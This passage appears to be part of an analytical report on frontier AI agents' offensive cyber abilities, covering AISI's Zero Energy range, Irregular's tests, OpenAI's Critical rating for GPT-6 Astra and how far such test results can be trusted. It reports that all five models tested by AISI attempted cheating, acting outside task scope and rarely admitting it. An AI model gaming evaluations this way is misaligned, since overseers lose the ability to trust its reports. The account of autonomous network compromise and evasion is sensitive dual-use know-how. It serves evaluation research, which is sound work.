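GPT-5.5's results also varied a lot between attempts under identical conditions. In three rounds of the web tasks, it found 31 different flaws, but only 17 of them in more than one round. In one network, it failed to break into a service with a standard toolkit, but on another attempt it wrote its own exploit and got in. Its score on the network tasks was 31.7% on average but 43.9% when any success in three attempts counted. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try again without consequences.

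Irrelevant machines have a smaller effect on the outcome. In Jiang and colleagues' study, increasing the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50 lowered each model's success rate by around 10 percentage points and raised the number of actions in a typical attempt by 51–74%. On an undefended network, the extra actions mainly make an attack slower and more expensive.

### Agents are noisy

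Some of Liu and colleagues' networks had defences, including antivirus software, machines that restarted periodically, and honeypots (decoy systems set up to expose intruders). In some networks, an AI agent played the defender and reacted to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins.

Antivirus software did not reliably stop the attacks. When it deleted a file an agent had planted, the agent could alter the file and quickly regain its foothold. But the agents also set off honeypots repeatedly and left warnings in the logs, so an attentive security team would have had plenty of evidence.

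These observations of the agents' behaviour don't measure how likely an attack would be to succeed against a competent defensive team, but they suggest that agents that do well on undefended ranges may be relying on behaviour that would expose them on a defended network. The Last Ones gives a model no reason to avoid detection, so completing it doesn't show whether the model could stay undetected.

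### Which failures newer models have overcome

Singer and colleagues used the logs of their 2025 attempts to find out why models without the helper layer failed. Their findings are a baseline for checking which weaknesses have since disappeared.

Between 6% and 41% of the relevant tasks failed because the model got the commands wrong, and a single failed exploit could hide everything behind it. Newer models are much better at getting commands right. GPT-5.5 can write a working exploit when a standard tool fails, and both it and Mythos Preview can complete 32 dependent steps. They still make mistakes, but those mistakes end the attack less often.

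**Unstable footholds.** Sonnet 4 often had to exploit a machine again each time it ran a command there, and this became less reliable with every machine added to the chain. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 set up lasting connections from one part of a network to the next, so it avoided this problem at least some of the time.

The 2025 agents kept the output of every command in the model's working text. In one attempt, 108 commands produced 54,000 tokens of text, including more than 30,000 characters from a single command. This most likely made it hard for the model to keep to its plan. The strongest models can now manage much longer operations. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones after using tens of millions of tokens.

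Incalmo's three failures came in networks where the agent had to scan once from outside and again after getting in. The agent did not scan again from inside, and the model did not seem to account for a scan giving different results from a different position. GPT-5.5 has done this, scanning the deeper part of a network from its second foothold.

**Some agents give up.** In 2025, PentestGPT, an earlier version of the security-testing agent, ran at most six commands before it stopped. Some recent models still stop early. GPT-5.6 Luna made 86 tool calls in a typical attempt, compared with 138 for Kimi K3, and had the lowest success rate of the four models in that study.

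In the 2025 attempts, 47–90% of commands were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and the network. Agents in mid-2026 still spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, where an experienced tester would have moved on. Larger budgets leave more room for this waste but don't fix it.

Missing openings is the agents' clearest remaining weakness in the two independent studies, both in web applications and inside networks. Neither study tested Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether the strongest models still have this weakness.

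## Can AI agents compromise hardened systems?

The strongest models can compromise hardened systems under favourable conditions. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had taken control of a simulated company network that its builders had tried hard to secure. OpenAI also reports that one of them, GPT-6 Astra, broke through the defences of a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. But nobody was guarding the simulated network, and GPT-6 Astra failed against most of the real products that outside testers gave it.

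The agents that independent researchers tested in mid-2026 often missed openings the test designers had left for them. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is a stricter test of the same ability because it has no deliberate openings.

### A network with no planted route

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate Active Directory forests (corporate, management and R&D), according to Help Net Security's account of AISI's technical report. A forest is a self-contained collection of accounts, machines and permissions, so an intruder who controls one does not automatically control the others. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company.

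In The Last Ones, the designers planted a weakness for the agent to find, so they knew a solution existed. They planted no route in Zero Energy, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, based on another outlet's summary, that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal. If that is right, nobody knew beforehand whether Zero Energy had a solution.

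The agent starts on an attacker's machine connected to the network, but it has no login. Its goal is to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password. This kind can be used to log in without the password itself, so an intruder who has it can control the research systems. AISI told the agent the goal but gave it no hints.

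| Model | Released | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. Even a perfect record does not show that a model always succeeds, since a model with an 80% success rate would succeed in twelve straight runs about 7% of the time.

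GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI allows for each attempt at The Last Ones. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At that price, money would hardly limit an attacker, so the time matters more. A five-hour attack could start after the office closes and finish before midnight, whereas defenders would have nearly two days to notice one that took 42 hours.

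### Research during the attack

When a service resisted them, the Astra models formed hypotheses about how it worked, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built tools they lacked and repaired broken ones. The work drew on cryptography, network protocol analysis and operating system internals. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described this as "original and experimental security research", a behaviour it had not seen before.

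Some of the novelty may come from the range. A model can follow a planted route by recognising familiar weaknesses, so AISI's earlier ranges gave models less reason to experiment. Models had also improvised on a smaller scale before. In the Fudan University study, GPT-5.5 wrote its own exploit when a standard toolkit failed. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also tested on Zero Energy and never solved it, so the Astra models must have some ability it lacked.

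The jump from no successes to 23 out of 23 suggests that the newer models got past a single obstacle, rather than becoming slightly more reliable at every step. Gradual improvement would probably have produced some intermediate results, such as the three-in-ten success rate that Mythos Preview first managed on The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol may have met a step that it couldn't do at all. A model that can do that step, and can retry everything else for hours without penalty, will nearly always succeed. This is an inference from the results, and there may have been several such obstacles, but it implies that the perfect success rate depends partly on the lack of a penalty for retrying.

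AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The range took five months to design, build and secure, but it was solved the first time AISI used it. AISI had already been raising its forecasts throughout the year, according to the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, but progress still exceeded them.

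### How much the caveats matter

The most important caveat is that the range had no security team to respond to the attacks. Its automated protection did not stop the models, but an agent that experiments on live services for 15 hours would give a security team many failed attempts to notice. The test doesn't show how many of the 23 successful runs a competent team would have caught, and it could be nearly all of them.

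The starting position also made the test easier than AISI intended. The models were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services directly, including the servers that manage the company's accounts. AISI's checks missed the error, according to Diario TI. The models therefore skipped initial access, and the network they attacked was less well separated than the design the NCSC had reviewed. This weakens the claim that the network had no known way through.

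The isolation mistake doesn't make the result trivial. The models still had no logins, and GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage but failed. Real networks also contain errors that nobody has noticed. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test models starting both outside and inside the network. Comparing the two will show how much the mistake helped.

AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well on the range's simulated machines. Credential Guard hides stored login secrets from an intruder who already controls a machine. The test was about obtaining a login secret, so turning Credential Guard off could matter a lot, but only if the models' routes relied on secrets it would have hidden.

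The patches were also from before September 2026, so they were at least two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Current patches might have blocked some attack routes, but they would help less against a model that can find new flaws itself. It is unclear how much the Astra models relied on flaws that vendors had since fixed.

The goal was only to gain administrative control. An attacker who wanted the design files of Calder, the invented sensor company, would still have to find them and copy them out of the network. This is probably easier than gaining control if nobody is monitoring the network, but if someone is, copying many files gives them another chance to notice the attack.

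As in its other cyber tests, AISI switched off the models' safeguards. In a passage that Mathur quotes, AISI says a real attacker would still have to get past the models' safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access, and "avoid or outpace" any security team.

AISI still calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The results could therefore understate the models' skill while exaggerating the danger to a well-guarded company.

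### Attempts on real products

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra using FrontierCyber, its suite of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model a security objective, such as running code on a device, and Irregular can check whether the model achieved it. The challenges have no planted flaws or prepared solutions. Some require the model to find a zero-day, while others can be solved by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic set-up.

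Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on this suite and two others. CyScenarioBench is the suite of long attack scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model scored 0% at the end of 2025. The Atomic Challenges are 22 short tasks that each test one kind of skill.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
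| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite (7 challenges) | 0 solved | 0 solved |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges, up from 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved.

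Irregular predicted the difficulty levels, and its predictions don't match these models' results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Elite challenges do seem to be harder. If they were no harder than Hard ones, GPT-6 Astra would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven. GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a 27% chance, so its failures are little evidence that Elite challenges are harder.

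Irregular describes three of the zero-days in general terms. One, in the latest version of a widely used open-source database system, let an attacker who could connect to a vulnerable server run commands there and read its data. Another let an app on a modern, up-to-date phone change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. The third let the model run its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox in an ordinary browser.

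These three results differ greatly in importance. The database flaw could give an attacker a foothold in a company, while the phone flaw works only if the victim has already installed a malicious app. A count of solved challenges or zero-days does not show these differences.

GPT-6 Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at long operations. On CyScenarioBench, it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average success rate was 59%, or about 66% without the scenario it never solved, which is still far below its perfect record on Zero Energy. So the model's reliability on a single range does not carry over to other operations, even simulated ones.

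Evasion, or avoiding detection, hardly improved. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once and averaged 100% in both other categories, so the two tasks it never solved must both be evasion tasks. Its 52% average on evasion therefore combines tasks it can often do with tasks it perhaps cannot do at all. The number of tasks is small, and avoiding a particular security tool is not the same as hiding from a team of people. But this result is the best available hint about evasion, which Zero Energy left out, and it suggests that the large gains in finding and exploiting flaws did not bring similar gains in stealth.

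### OpenAI's two conditions for "Critical"

OpenAI separately concluded that GPT-6 Astra could attack hardened systems. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level requires. GPT-5.6 Sol was at the High level for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the next level, Critical, for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it concluded that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level.

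A model is Critical if it can, without help, produce working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

The word "Critical" covers two different conditions. The first is about breaking products, and a model could meet it by working on a copy of a browser in a laboratory, without attacking an organisation. The second is about whole operations, so it is much closer to what people mean by automating a cyberattack end to end.

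### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's evidence includes ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it, but no working example of an attack. It makes five attempts at each flaw. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, the last of which is running code of the attacker's choice. A single attempt that achieves this earns full marks for that flaw.

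GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. But the flaws were old enough for the model to have learned about them in training, and OpenAI warns that this may have inflated the score. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the target flaw, then recalled another known flaw in the same software and used that instead. The test also covers only V8, not the whole browser, so a perfect score does not mean the model could take over a computer running Chrome.

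OpenAI then built a newer set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. According to noze, it scored 39.0% on the newer set, and the gap between this and 100% shows how much the result depends on recent flaws.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. ExploitBench counts the best of a model's five attempts, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of successful code execution. With only 20 flaws, the share that a model exploits at least once must be a multiple of 5%, so 39.0% must measure something else, most likely an average over attempts. The newer flaws could also be harder. Even so, the 39% result is better evidence of the model's skill than the 100% result, because the model might have memorised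 the older flaws but cannot have memorised the newer ones.

Both sets start from a known flaw, but the first condition for Critical is about unknown ones. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench comes closer to testing that condition. Its 22 targets resemble software that OpenAI uses to contain and process untrusted files and code, and all but one of their flaws were zero-days. GPT-6 Astra broke into ten of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. The models had the source code, and OpenAI doesn't rely on this software alone for its security, so these targets were less well protected than a complete system would be.

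The most relevant evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's own experts asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software, including a browser and an operating system kernel (the core program that controls everything else). The model had the source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. The experts could step in for safety and check the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

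The model produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked the model to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the finished attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. GPT-6 Astra also took less than 12 hours to build an operating system attack that turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

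The experts intervened once in the browser test, to correct the target, and did not help with the attack. This is closer to setting a new goal than to helping a stuck agent. The intervention would matter more if the model had wrongly treated the task as finished and an attacker without such expertise would have made the same mistake.

### Which condition does the evidence support?

Nearly all of this evidence is about the first condition. ExploitBench, its newer version and Sandbox Bench all test whether a model can exploit software. OpenAI says it designed the expert-led tests to assess whether a model can develop zero-day exploits against real, hardened targets. None of these tests involves moving through a company's network towards a goal.

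OpenAI doesn't explicitly say which condition GPT-6 Astra meets. But its plain-language explanation of the rating, which it repeats in its *Safety overview* (2026), says the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems". This paraphrases the first condition and leaves out the second. The Critical rating is therefore not proof that GPT-6 Astra can carry out whole attacks on hardened organisations.

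Irregular's findings make even the first condition harder to judge. Irregular wrote that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems at first to contradict OpenAI's account of attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

Both findings can be true because the tests differed. Irregular's tests ran without public internet access, while OpenAI's model could use the web and had up to 64 copies working together for as long as 41 hours. In Irregular's browser example, the sandbox was switched off from the start, so the success could not count as compromising a fully hardened browser. "Fully hardened" may also be a stricter standard than OpenAI's "hardened". Outsiders can't settle this because both organisations are withholding details of flaws that may still be unpatched.

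Irregular's result casts doubt on the word "many" in OpenAI's condition, but not on the claim that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes break hardened software. OpenAI describes two successes in its expert-led tests but doesn't say how many targets the model failed to compromise. In Irregular's own suite, the model failed on 140 of 226 challenges. The zero-days in databases, phones and OpenAI's test software show that GPT-6 Astra can attack a wider range of products, but not all of those products were strongly protected.

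The rating depends on what "many" means. If a handful of widely used products is enough, GPT-6 Astra probably meets the first condition, since a single flaw in a popular browser exposes a vast number of computers. If the condition requires success against most kinds of hardened critical system, the published evidence is far from showing that the model meets it. A cautious developer might reasonably choose the first reading, because treating a dangerous model as safe does more harm than adding unnecessary protections. That is a good reason for OpenAI's decision, but it isn't additional evidence of what the model can do.

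Zero Energy, which came three months later, is the best evidence for the second condition. AISI gave the models only a goal, and they devised new techniques to reach it in a network with substantial defences. According to cursdeguvernare.ro, the behaviour AISI saw supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The second condition also refers only to "hardened targets" and omits the first condition's "real-world", so a simulated network might qualify. But the models started further inside the network than AISI intended, so the attack is hard to call end to end.

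No published test has shown a model breaking into a computer through an up-to-date browser and then taking over a hardened network from there. GPT-6 Astra has done each step in a separate test, so it might be able to do both in a row. However, the browser attack works only if somebody opens the attacker's file, and Zero Energy had no users who might open one. The model would also have to choose a suitable target and find the flaw without knowing in advance which software the company used. It would then need to stay hidden long enough to use its foothold, and GPT-6 Astra improved least at evasion.

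## How far can the test results be trusted?

The test results are good evidence that some models are much stronger than others, but poor evidence of exact success rates. A score can be too low because the tester gave the model too small a budget, or too high because the model had already seen the answer or broke the rules. Many of the best-known results also come from about ten attempts at a single network.

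### Small budgets hide ability

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported a joint study with Irregular. Both organisations ran some of their private cyber tests with unusually high limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds of acting and reading the result. Older models had gained little from higher limits, but models released in November 2025 made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual amount. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

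Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At the same pace, another 25 points would take a total budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

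A single attempt at AISI's limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing a model properly is expensive because it takes many tasks and several attempts at each. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation of 107 tasks with five attempts each, which could use up to 27 billion tokens at 50 million tokens per attempt. Cheaper tests can replace part of a full evaluation. Data from 20 runs, cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell one generation of models from the next, but predicting which new tasks a new model would solve remained hard.

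A later, larger AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), included results for ten models on 71 CTF tasks. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even these scores understate what the models could do with more tokens.

Low token limits reduce measured performance most on long tasks. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. No model it tested could complete The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. The limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, time horizons grew about 60% faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of five months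 to about three.

But a bigger token budget doesn't fix every failure. McFadyen and colleagues found that the later version of Mythos Preview's performance on The Last Ones levelled off within the 100 million tokens allowed, with some steps still incomplete on average. The model failed four of its ten attempts, and more tokens alone might not have changed that.

Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that testers should publish a curve of performance against computing effort instead of a single number. This would make it easier to compare results from testers who use different limits, such as AISI and the Fudan University researchers.

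### Simple scaffolds and no human helper

McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept the scaffold simple. It let the model summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up and submit another answer after a wrong one. They describe the results as a lower bound on what such simple methods can achieve. An attacker who spent months tuning a scaffold to one kind of target would presumably do better.

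Some success rates have little room to rise. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, in all 12 attempts, so a better scaffold could only make it faster or cheaper there, or help it solve something harder. According to Engadget, AISI saw novel behaviour that led it to think the Astra models could probably do more than it had reported.

Testing a model without a human helper is the right way to find out whether AI can carry out an operation alone, but the score probably understates how much damage a criminal could do with the model.

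### When the model has seen the answer

A model may have learned the solution to a public test during training. This is called contamination, and the score then reflects the model's memory more than its skill. Contamination may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did much better on old browser flaws than on recent ones.

Private tests reduce the risk that a model has already seen the solutions. In December 2024, the US government's AI safety institute tested OpenAI's o1 on Cybench, a public set of CTF tasks (US AISI, 2024). The UK's AISI and Irregular now use private suites for their main results, though a private puzzle may still resemble a public one. Zero Energy is better protected than most tests. It had no planted route, so there was no official solution to leak, and Mathur reports that AISI ran every attempt with the internet off.

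Models can also benefit from work that earlier attempts left behind in the target. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research organisation RAND, describes one model saving time and money by using another model's progress on the same system. RAND was mainly worried about victims who clean up an intrusion badly. But testers must also reset the target between attempts, or one model will get credit for another's work.

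In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the model also had help from feedback on whether it had succeeded. On a set of difficult academic questions, the gain from repeated answers was 9 percentage points without this kind of feedback and 25 with it. The effect is probably smaller on CTF tasks, because a player can often recognise the hidden string, but the cyber tests included no runs without feedback for comparison.

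### Breaking the rules

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models try to get round the rules of AISI's cyber tests. Every task requires the model to hack something, but only within a defined scope. AISI counts it as cheating when a model acts outside that scope or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't allow. An action can count as cheating even if the model didn't mean to deceive anyone.

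All five models attempted it, and AISI hadn't prompted any of them to do so. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's cheating rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, a total consistent with five attempts at each of 95 tasks. These rates are lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted cases may have missed some. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter a good deal.

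The rates count attempts to cheat, so they don't show how much cheating raised any score. In the worst case, if all of GPT-5.4's 67 runs had succeeded only by cheating and nobody had noticed, its overall score would have been 14 points too high. AISI believes cheating did not affect its published results, because its staff checked the transcripts by hand and, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully.

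That assurance depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise cheating. They can't rely on the models' own accounts, since the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked. The written reasoning isn't much better evidence, because Opus 4.7 produced none in 87% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder. AISI expects that more capable models may find cheating methods that are harder to detect.

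### How one scoring choice moved a result from 11 hours to 270

When cheating is common, the tester also has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. There were three ways to treat those attempts:

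| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

None of these three approaches is neutral. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits a skill the test wasn't meant to measure. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

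The estimates differ so much partly because they extend beyond the tasks themselves. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day. Any horizon much longer than a day therefore depends on the shape of the fitted curve. On a logistic curve like AISI's, with the slope *k* set to 1, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon would succeed on 59% of eight-hour tasks. With a 71-hour horizon it would succeed on 90% of them, and with a 270-hour horizon on 97%. So near the top of the curve, a difference of seven percentage points can nearly quadruple the horizon. (METR's actual curve may have a different slope.)

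AISI's cyber horizons for the strongest models have the same weakness. A benchmark score is less sensitive to disputed runs, because if 10% of a model's runs are in dispute, its average success rate can change by at most 10 percentage points.

### What ten attempts can show

Even with no cheating and an ample budget, luck affects the result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, that range is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would get three or more successes only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer only about 2.5% of the time.

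A perfect record is easier to calculate. A model with a true success rate of *p* succeeds 12 times in a row with probability *p*¹², and this equals 2.5% when *p* is about 74%. Here are the exact intervals for some of AISI's main results, assuming that attempts are independent:

| Model and range | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
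| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

In twenty attempts between them, the later version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times and the earlier version three, a difference that could easily be chance. If both versions were equally good, nine successes would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it was stronger.

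Small samples are enough to show that one model is better than another at a task when the difference is large. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, the chance of such a result from two equally capable models would be about 1 in 360. But AISI would need about 80 attempts to estimate a success rate near 30% to within 10 percentage points.

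### Twelve attempts at one network

These intervals account for chance variation between attempts on the same network, but not for which network AISI happened to build. Suppose AISI had drawn Zero Energy at random from a large collection of similarly hardened networks. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and by the same calculation as before, one success out of one is compatible with its being able to solve anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of the collection. A thousand more runs on Zero Energy would barely change that range. In reality, AISI designed the network rather than drawing it at random, and a misconfigured router made it easier than intended, so the result is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

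The agents' results in the Fudan University study varied between networks, so differences between networks matter in practice. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long scenarios at least once, which is better evidence of how it performs across different networks than Zero Energy. With only ten scenarios, though, the confidence interval for that success rate is wide, from about 56% to nearly 100%.

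Jiang and colleagues did the opposite, testing many networks with few attempts at each. This is a good way to estimate an average across networks but doesn't show how reliably a model would beat any particular one. All their networks also came from the same stock of vulnerable systems, so they are less varied than you might expect from so many. The ideal test would include many different networks and several attempts at each, but that is hard to do when a single hardened range takes five months to build.

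### Who runs the tests?

OpenAI sets its own thresholds for dangerous capability, runs many of the tests and decides whether its models have crossed them. It has real advantages as a tester, because it can find out what was in the training data and run 64 copies of a model at once. But it also chooses what to publish. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get round cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't judge how good that result is without seeing the requests.

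A developer has reasons both to overstate and to understate its model's cyber abilities. High scores help sell the model to defenders, but a Critical rating brings extra restrictions and bad publicity. OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra is dangerous is therefore more credible than a claim that it was safe would have been, even if the individual scores deserve some suspicion.

Outside firms are more independent than a developer's own testers, but not completely independent. Irregular used its own test suites and worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. In its report, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security but doesn't state who paid for the evaluation. A firm that relies on developers for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Still, Irregular did report that a model advertised as the strongest in cybersecurity failed against fully hardened targets.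 Outsiders can't check Irregular's scores because the test suites are private.

METR reported that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

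AISI is part of the UK government, so it doesn't need developers' money, but it does need their cooperation. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary, and it can switch off the filters that would otherwise block many of its tests because it is a trusted testing partner. A company that disliked the results could presumably withdraw that access. AISI has published its own mistakes, including the router error in Zero Energy, which is some reason to trust the rest of its reporting.

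SpecterOps, a company that sells ready-made and custom ranges for testing AI, helped AISI build Zero Energy. Its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building AISI's earlier ranges. SpecterOps has no obvious interest in whether a particular model succeeds, but it benefits if people think the ranges are realistic. The NCSC's review of Zero Energy's design was a useful check on that range's realism.

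AISI's tasks are mostly private too. It has released some of its software, including Inspect, which runs the tests, and Transect, which helps reviewers follow what an agent did. Other researchers can therefore examine how AISI runs its tests, but they can't repeat them without the tasks and full transcripts. The closest thing to an independent check by another government is a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published in July 2026. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so others can test it too.

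Open academic benchmarks are the easiest to check. Auditors could find the errors in CVE-Bench's scoring because the tasks were public. But public tasks can also end up in models' training data, and academics generally have smaller budgets. Without special access, they also face refusals like Claude's in the Fudan University study, which AISI can largely avoid. Academic scores are therefore likely to be too low for the strongest models on new tasks, and may be too high on old ones.

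AISI's results deserve the most weight in judging whether a model has an ability at all, because they combine private tasks, large budgets, manual review and funding from outside the industry. The evidence is stronger where testers using different tasks agree. All three testers found GPT-6 Astra far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol: AISI on Zero Energy, Irregular on its long scenarios and OpenAI on its sandbox software. The testers aren't entirely independent, since Irregular has built tasks for AISI and OpenAI supplied the models to both, but it seems unlikely that the same mistake produced all three gaps. The perfect scores on Zero Energy lack this support, because only AISI has published results on that range.

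## Would success in a simulated network carry over to a real organisation?

Success in a simulated network would probably carry over to an organisation with neglected systems and nobody watching them. Nobody knows whether it would carry over to one with a competent security team, because there seems to be no published test in which human defenders tried to stop a leading model. Real networks may have defences that most simulated ones lack, but they also have forgotten servers, careless staff and settings that nobody has checked for years, which help an attacker.

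### Agents against professionals on a live network

The closest thing to a direct comparison took place on a large research university's computer science networks, which contain about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten penetration testers, professionals who attack systems with the owner's permission. The Stanford-led team paid each tester $2,000, gave them the access an ordinary student has and asked them to work for at least ten hours.

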